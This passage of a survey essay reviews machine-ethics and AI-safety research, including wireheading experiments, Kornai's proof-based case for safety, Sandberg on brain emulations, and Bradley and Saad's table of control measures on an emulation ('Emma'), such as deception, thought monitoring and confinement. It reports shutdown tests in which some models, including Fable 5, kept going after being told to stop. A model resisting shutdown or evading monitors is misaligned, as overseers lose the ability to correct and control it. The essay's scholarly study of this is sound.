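They tested part of it in a small simulated world with eleven levels. The top level has one state and each of the other ten has five. The learner moves down one level at a time and then returns to the top. One state on the last level is dangerous. The learner receives ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, which don't reflect the danger, and during the first stage it also receives a "social reward" of −100 for the dangerous action.

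The learner uses SARSA, a standard method that keeps a running estimate, Q, of the future reward from taking each action in each state. At the end of the first stage, Potapov and Rodionov change the ordinary rewards at random. One learner continues to receive social rewards, another loses them, and a third loses them but keeps a copy of its old estimates, Q′, as an extra source of reward:

```
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + (1−γ)·γ_m·Q′(s,a) + γ·Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]
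```

Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α sets how fast the learner updates its estimates, γ discounts later rewards, and γ_m sets how much the old values count. Potapov and Rodionov measured how often each learner reached the dangerous state, and the percentages below are their results.

| World | Social rewards continue | Social rewards stop | Rewards stop, old values kept |
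|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has a certain result | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Each action has two possible results | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Two possible results, more regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

These figures can't be shares of all actions, since the dangerous action comes up at most once in eleven moves, or about 9% of the time. They are more useful for comparing the learners than as absolute rates. The learner that kept its old values avoided the danger about as well as the one still receiving social rewards.

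This result is modest because the danger stayed in the same place, so the learner only had to remember a warning rather than recognise a new danger. The learner also couldn't change Q′, so the experiment didn't test whether a machine would wirehead.

In another experiment, the learner shares its world with a second agent and has to work out what that agent wants without seeing its rewards or actions. The learner repeats an action in a given state for a while and counts how often it returns to that state. It takes more frequent returns after one action than another as a sign that the second agent prefers that action. The second agent earned almost as much as it did when the learner was given the second agent's rewards directly.

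The learner adopts whatever values it finds, so it would learn bad ones from a bad teacher. Potapov and Rodionov avoid this by assuming at first that the other agents have perfect values. They leave open how to combine the values of agents who disagree. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, later developed a related idea, in which an agent treats the reward signal as evidence about the true utility function. A constraint on the agent's actions, defined in terms of its beliefs, removes the incentive to wirehead. Unlike a ban on wireheading, this doesn't require the designer to list which actions count as wireheading.

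### Kornai's case for a mathematical guarantee

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, wants a guarantee that holds whatever utility function a machine has. He asks only that the guarantee prevent an existential threat, not that it make the machine serve people or share their values.

Kornai begins by estimating how reliable a safeguard would have to be. Natural causes produce a mass extinction about once in 10^8 years, and he asks that a machine be no more dangerous than that. If a machine performed up to 10^56 logic operations a year and a single error could destroy humanity, it could make no more than one error in 10^64 operations. The best measurements in physics are accurate to about one part in 10^12, so Kornai concludes that no physical safeguard could come close.

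The figure of 10^64 depends heavily on the speed he assumes. He allows one operation per Planck time, roughly the shortest interval that has meaning in physics, which comes to about 6 × 10^50 operations a year, not 10^56. The limit should therefore be nearer one in 10^59. For a processor doing a billion operations a second, it would be about one in 10^25.

Correcting the number isn't enough to defend physical safeguards, but the comparison with physics has a deeper problem, because the accuracy of a measurement differs from the failure rate of a lock. Six independent locks that each fail once in 10^11 times would all fail together only once in 10^66. Making them independent is difficult, though, because an intelligent machine might find one trick that opens all six. Kornai acknowledges that a mathematical guarantee can't rule out hardware faults, and neither can Omohundro's safety proofs.

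Kornai's alternative, which he calls the method of bounds, gives up precision for reliability. Suppose someone wants to choose the best 500 of 1,000 books by checking every possible selection. There are more than 4^500/1,001 selections, so at a billion a second the search would take over 10^289 seconds. This lower bound is enough to show that the search can't be done. Similarly, no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever its goals. Kornai hopes to show that it is likewise impossible for a rational machine to reject morality.

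Kornai estimates that there is at least one error per million papers in mathematics and physics. He therefore prefers short arguments that many people can check, and he wants a computer to verify them.

### From purposive agency to the PGC

The argument he relies on comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's book *Reason and Morality* (1978). It applies to any agent that can act for a purpose and reason about what it does. Kornai gives these main steps, shortened from a longer chain:

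1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. That purpose is good, by my own definition of good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere.
6. Other agents have the same right, for the same reason.
7. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

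The result is the principle of generic consistency (PGC), which requires an agent to respect the freedom and well-being of those it acts upon as well as its own. If the argument is sound, an agent that rejects the PGC contradicts itself. The argument would then override Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for machines able to follow the reasoning.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is the hardest to accept. The chess robot needs to stay switched on, but it can want this without believing that anyone has a duty not to unplug it. If it doesn't claim a right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant that right to others. Gewirth anticipated this objection and argued against it at length, but philosophers remain divided. Kai Nielsen, one of the critics Kornai quotes, thought the conclusion "just has to be wrong".

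Kornai says that machines will have to behave morally "provided Gewirth's argument can be formally shown to be conclusive". Müller leaves out this condition when he summarises the paper in his editorial. Nobody had produced the formal proof by 2014, so the paper was proposing a research programme.

Kornai sees three difficulties that would remain even if the proof succeeded. One is that a machine might not recognise humans as agents, just as people have few qualms about using earthworms as bait. He suggests building in the ability to recognise agents, or trying to derive it from first principles, but has no proof that either would work.

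The prospect of contradicting itself may also be a weak deterrent for a machine. People eat cheesecake while knowing they shouldn't, and a machine with conflicting drives might behave similarly. Kornai hopes more rational machines would restrain the others, which assumes they would also be more powerful.

Finally, Gewirth's argument depends on the logic it uses, and a machine might use a different one. Kornai hopes for a theorem showing that if one system of logic contains the argument, any system that can prove more must also prove the argument. He calls this a "son of Lindström" theorem, after Lindström's theorem, which identifies first-order logic as the strongest logic with certain properties. He argues that machines that accepted the PGC would then have an evolutionary advantage. But being able to prove more theorems doesn't guarantee that a machine will get more resources, and a machine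 could prove the PGC without acting on it.

### What the formal proof settled

Five years later, in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) wrote out Gewirth's argument in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which can verify all of it on an ordinary laptop in less than a second. They also used a model finder to confirm that their assumptions don't contradict one another.

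The proof adds premises that Gewirth had left unstated, because the argument is not valid without them. One is that if an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then there is an obligation to bring it about. Another is that if something ought to be the case, it also ought to be possible. The proof also defines a right as an obligation on everyone not to interfere. These assumptions take the proof from step 4 to step 5, so someone who rejected that step before can now reject the added premise about goodness. The proof is useful because it shows exactly what such a person has to deny, but it gives them no new reason to accept that premise.

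Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's work also bears on whether a machine would recognise humans as agents. They assume that being an agent is an essential property of whatever has it, and derive from this that anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is an agent from everyone else's. But the proof doesn't specify which things are agents, so a machine could accept all of it and still classify people as automata. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't endorse Gewirth's theory or Kornai's use of it, and describe their work as a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim.

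Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, treat the formalisation Kornai had called for as accomplished, though they say much of the rest is still a research plan. They argue that training a machine to share human values may wear off as the machine develops, while its ability to reason should only improve, so safety should depend on reasoning. They propose to test systems that combine learning with logic in a closed environment where the systems can only prove theorems. They haven't settled whether the logical part should be able to overrule the part that maximises utility, so a machine might prove that it ought to spare people but still harm them if that maximises utility.

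In the talk *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) still held that any agent is bound by the PGC once it admits that it can reason and set its own goals. He added that developers generally train language models not to admit to setting their own goals. This is a problem for a safety guarantee, because a machine could avoid the obligation by never making the admission.

AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of major mathematical results, so formal proof takes much less work than it did when Kornai wrote. One of his examples, a theorem about finite groups, had taken fifteen people six years to formalise, many of them working part-time. These systems could help his programme by showing whether weaker premises would be enough to prove the PGC, or by settling the "son of Lindström" theorem if someone can state it precisely. They won't settle whether needing something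 gives an agent a right to it, because the proof assumes this as a premise, which Gewirth's critics can still reject.

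## The limits of machine ethics and the moral status of emulated brains

Even if Kornai is right that reason compels a machine to accept the PGC, a care robot that accepts it must still decide what to do when a patient refuses his medicine. The PGC requires the robot to respect both the patient's freedom and his well-being, and here it can't fully respect both. Machine ethics deals with decisions like this. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) accepts that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but argues that it can't guarantee good behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world.

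*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of "ethical machine". An ethically aligned machine behaves acceptably, as a cash machine does when it doesn't defraud its users. A machine with a capacity for ethical reasoning works out the answer to a moral problem itself. Many machines can be aligned without this capacity. Recognising people may be difficult for a factory system that stops whenever someone walks in, but its designers have already decided what it should do when it detects them. Ethical reasoning becomes useful when nobody can write a complete rule in advance and the machine will meet too many kinds of situation to list, as the care robot will. Its designers can give it general principles to apply, or examples of good decisions from which to infer a rule.

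### Obstacles to a guarantee

Some philosophers hold that certain moral dilemmas have no right answer. Cave and colleagues put the disagreement in mathematical terms. If there is always a fact about which action is better, one can rank all possible actions in a single order. If values such as health and autonomy have no common scale, one can rank only some pairs of actions. Here are three things the care robot might do, with invented scores:

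| Action | Health | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the patient once | 6 | 8 |
| Nag him all day | 5 | 6 |
| Hide the medicine in his food | 9 | 1 |

Reminding him scores higher than nagging him on both health and autonomy, but neither reminding him nor hiding the medicine scores higher than the other on both. A programmer can force a ranking by weighting the scores. With equal weights, reminding wins by 14 to 10. If health counts three times as much as autonomy, hiding the medicine wins by 28 to 26. The robot's answer therefore depends on the weights, and the robot can't show that they are right.

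Limits on computation would remain even if everyone agreed about values. Cave and colleagues cite Brundage's point that predicting the effects of an action in a complex social situation can take more computation than any machine has, so even an infallible moral reasoner with perfect information might act wrongly. For example, a triage system choosing the order in which doctors treat twenty casualties has about 2.4 × 10^18 options, and checking a billion a second would take 77 years. A simple rule, such as treating the most urgent case first, is quick and usually gives a good answer, but it doesn't guarantee the order that saves the most lives.

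A machine also has to identify which facts matter. Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, considers a robot whose only rule is that it is wrong to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. Given information about who owns the cans of each colour, the robot can decide which orders to refuse. But if the operator's red tower stands beside someone else's blue one, the robot has to work out that the red tower could fall on the blue one, without also checking thousands of irrelevant possibilities, such as whether the crash will change the colour of the walls. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of telling a machine what it can safely ignore. More training data would help, but data cover only past situations. The London policy institute Chatham House points out that one can rarely guarantee that a system in an open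 environment won't meet something it is ill equipped to handle.

Machine ethics can still be useful despite these limits. People also face dilemmas, run out of time and overlook side effects, but moral education is still worthwhile. If a care robot without moral reasoning mishandles 5% of refusals and one with it mishandles 1%, the second is better. Cave and colleagues think most people in the field would be content with this kind of gradual improvement. They add that small errors become serious when a manufacturer repeats them everywhere. At the 1% rate, a million robots that each handle one refusal a day would make 10,000 mistakes a day, and many would be the same mistake. A superintelligent machine is a harder case because a single failure might be irreversible.

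### Good machines and bad outcomes

Brundage goes further and argues that even if machine ethics were technically solved, it wouldn't be enough to ensure good social outcomes. One reason is that somebody has to choose to install it, and an army that wants a ruthless drone can leave it out.

Cave and colleagues describe several other risks. Hackers or malicious designers might corrupt the machine's moral reasoning, and a corrupted machine that was good at explaining itself could persuade people to accept harm. A robot that worked as intended could still spread its programmers' values to every hospital that bought it, including hospitals whose patients weigh health and autonomy differently. Nurses who left all refusals to the robot would lose practice at handling them, and the robot would then hand the hardest cases back to them, perhaps at very short notice. Cave and colleagues compare this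 to Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall.

The claim about social outcomes is convincing, but it would apply to almost any technology. For example, a perfect vaccine doesn't ensure that everyone gets vaccinated. The claim counts against relying on machine ethics alone, but it gives no reason to prefer machines without it.

### Language models trained on written principles

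Brundage wrote before anyone could test his argument on a general-purpose system. Anthropic now trains its Claude models partly on written principles. In the method it published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and further training rewards the answers that a model judges to fit them best. The principles are in ordinary language, so the model has to interpret them and resolve conflicts between them.

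In shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, models sometimes carried on after an operator told them to stop, including Anthropic's Fable 5 when it couldn't check who had given the order. Stopping on command is a much simpler requirement than most moral principles, so the tests give some evidence about how reliable trained behaviour is. They don't isolate the effect of written principles, and some refusals may have been reasonable caution. But the results fit Brundage's view that a machine can behave well most of the time even if good behaviour isn't guaranteed.

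Measuring moral behaviour more directly is difficult, for a reason Brundage would recognise. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that current attempts to benchmark the ethics of AI systems fail, because a benchmark needs correct answers to score against and a real dilemma may not have one. They prefer to talk about values rather than ethics, because a tester then has to say whose values the test measures. A score of 95% on a set of dilemmas would show that the model usually agrees with whoever wrote the answers.

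Cave and colleagues also warn that the abilities a machine needs for moral reasoning might make it a moral patient, something that can be wronged. Its owners might then have no right to use it as a tool or switch it off. Müller raises a similar possibility about any machine with real goals. Anders Sandberg's paper considers an emulated brain, which has a stronger claim to moral status because it would be a copy of a being that people already think they can wrong.

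### Whole brain emulation and the mouse's tail

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) discusses how people should treat whole brain emulations. To make one, researchers would scan a brain, build a software model of its physiology from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. The model would have to be detailed enough to reproduce what the brain does, but it wouldn't have to copy every molecule as long as it kept the causal structure that matters.

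Nobody knows whether this would work. It depends partly on whether functionalism is true, the view that a mind depends on what the brain's parts do rather than what they are made of. It also depends on whether a model can ignore everything below some level of detail and whether a scanner can detect everything above it. Sandberg, quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), describes emulation research as a way to test these assumptions.

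Researchers would probably work in steps, emulating animal brains before human ones, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. Emulated laboratory animals might replace real ones. An article carried by MacSurfer argues that worrying about software animals would be useful practice, because human emulations would raise much more complicated ethical questions. Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy for treating emulations. According to BioEdge, he thinks researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly.

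Pinching a real mouse's tail hurts it, so a researcher would need a good reason to do it and should prevent the pain if possible. Under the principle, the researcher should assume that an emulated mouse could feel the same pain, and should therefore follow the same rules. In an interview with Live Science, Sandberg suggests giving the emulation virtual painkillers or leaving the pain system out of the model.

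He also argues that even if the emulation feels nothing, pinching its simulated tail involves "the same cruel impulse" as pinching a real one. This would matter to philosophers who think cruelty to animals is wrong only because of its effect on people. But this argument is weaker, because a researcher who sincerely believes the software feels nothing need not have a cruel impulse, just as someone who shoots a video game character need not have one.

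### Objections to the principle

A simulated pain might not hurt anyone, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant measurable properties and works through the same causal processes. Chomanski reports a related suggestion by Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might depend on how neurons exchange information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulated mouse could flinch and squeak exactly like the original without feeling anything.

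Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) take the other side in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and they think some possible AIs would not differ from human beings in any such way. If Mandelbaum's suggestion is true, emulations would differ from human beings in a relevant way.

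Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he recommends a "better safe than sorry" approach. To reject that approach, a critic would have to show that emulations almost certainly feel nothing, which is much harder than showing that they might feel nothing.

He hopes that a human emulation could eventually provide evidence, because people could ask it whether it was conscious or in pain. Its answer would be less informative than it seems, because a faithful copy would reproduce the processes that make the original say "yes" and so would say "yes" whether or not it felt anything.

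Sandberg's cautious principle can also obscure the benefit of replacing animals with emulations. If a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that emulated mice feel pain, replacing 100 real mice with 100 emulations would cut the expected number of animals in pain from 100 to 10. Under the principle, each emulation counts as a mouse, so the replacement would not count as an improvement. Virtual painkillers would remove most of this difficulty, except in experiments that study pain itself.

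The principle is at least limited by the nature of the original, so simulated neurons alone don't give a program the moral claims of a mouse. Sandberg told Live Science that he once switched off his computer and wondered whether deleting the neural network on it had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolic networks of the bacteria he squashed by walking across the floor.

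### Copying a person

Scanning a human brain to emulate it would probably destroy the brain, so Sandberg compares the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A volunteer could consent to the scan, but if the emulation is a new person, it has not consented to anything, and a flawed scan might leave it brain-damaged. Sandberg thinks people would have a duty to care for such an emulation, and it is unclear whether it would be acceptable to store it until they could make a better version.

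Copies would cause trouble for laws that assume each person exists once. Suppose a married woman with $90,000 makes two emulations of herself. All three might have a claim to $30,000 each, or the original might keep everything. It isn't clear who is still married, or who is responsible for a crime she committed before the copying. If every copy can vote, anyone who can afford the hardware can get extra votes. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it.

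Deleting an emulation also differs from ordinary death. Sandberg says death is bad partly because it may involve suffering and partly because it irreversibly ends someone's experience and identity. If someone backs up an emulation on Monday, deletes it on Friday and restores the backup, the emulation loses only its memories since Monday. An emulation might therefore volunteer for a painful and lethal experiment. Sandberg leaves open whether that would be acceptable, though current views on self-experimentation rule it out. Someone would still have experienced the pain, even though restoring the backup would remove the memory of it.

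Emulations might also need rights that humans don't. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg asks whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time, so that it could deal properly with the rest of society. An emulation running a million times faster than a human brain would experience a day's wait for a reply as more than 2,700 years. Anyone with access to its hardware could copy, edit or erase it. Sandberg proposes strict privacy protection, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware, which is in a sense the emulation's body.

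Chomanski objects that the people enforcing these rights would be as imperfect as the people they were meant to restrain. He suggests that emulations could earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, or choose which country to belong to. This would work only if an emulation could leave its owner, because an owner who controls its hardware can also control its income and its contact with the agencies. Emulated animals couldn't sign contracts at all, so Chomanski would let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

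Emulation would also affect people who had no involvement with it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Whole brain emulation* notes that emulations could do most of the things humans can do, including work. An employer with one excellent emulated accountant could make a thousand copies. Sandberg expects a large "potential for chaos" and wants society to prepare before the technology is ready.

### When safety measures wrong the machine

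Several authors in the issue want to restrict, test or modify machines to keep them safe. Omohundro's first machines would shut down under specified conditions, and GOLEM would replace its own code whenever a new version scored better. Unlike a chess program, an emulated person might be wronged by these measures.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) develops this conflict through an imaginary emulation called Emma. In 2080 a company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and makes her safe before selling her services. The table shows six of the ten wrongs that Bradley and Saad identify.

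| What the company does | Why | The wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Makes Emma believe she has escaped | To see how she behaves when free | Deception |
| Monitors her thoughts | To detect hostile plans | Surveillance |
| Erases unwanted beliefs and goals | To align her with human values | Brainwashing |
| Keeps her in a secure virtual world | To prevent a real escape | Confinement |
| Limits her abilities | To keep her from becoming dangerous | Stunting |
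| Deletes unsatisfactory copies | To continue with better ones | Destruction |

The other four are creating her for the company's purposes, making her suffer, exploiting her labour and denying her a political voice.

Asking for Emma's consent wouldn't solve the problem, because consent has to be informed and the tests depend on deceiving her. The company would also be shaping the mind that gave the consent. A pleasant life afterwards wouldn't erase the earlier wrongs or help the copies already deleted.

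The company might reply that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad answer that companies that reason this way create the race they are trying to excuse. Their answer is weaker if an untested Emma could cause a catastrophe, since testing her might then be the lesser evil. But that risk is also a reason not to create her yet, and they recommend delaying such systems until the ethical problems are resolved.

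Their argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a human's below 1%. In the last stage of testing, copies of Emma live through about ten billion subjective years. At 1%, that amounts to an expected 100 million years of human-like life under these conditions. Someone confident in Mandelbaum's objection could reject the 1% figure, but the expected harm would be small only if they were extremely confident.

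### How close emulation is

In a separate forecasting model, Sandberg (2014) found a significant chance that whole brain emulation, if it is feasible, would arrive before 2064. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* describes a more ambitious project, which aimed to emulate a whole mouse brain and parts of a human one by 2023. In 2025, Bradley and Saad called progress towards detailed human emulation modest and said success might take decades, if it came at all. They also found recent advances impressive and thought AI could speed up the research.

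The Center on Long-Term Risk thought it plausible that other kinds of AI would arrive before brain emulations. By 2026 language models were already doing many kinds of skilled work, so the question of whether they are moral patients may become urgent before anyone emulates a mouse. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to the near-term successors of these models. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* also starts from emulations, which it treats as clear moral patients, and cites research finding that language models represent emotions in a structure resembling that of human feelings. The essay treats this resemblance as a necessary condition for moral consideration, not as proof. The resemblance is fairly weak evidence of feeling, because a model that learned to predict human writing would need to represent emotions whether or not it had any.

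Sandberg's principle gives little guidance on how to treat language models. A researcher can decide how to treat an emulated mouse by asking how to treat a real mouse, but a language model isn't a copy of any particular brain, so it has no original to compare it with.
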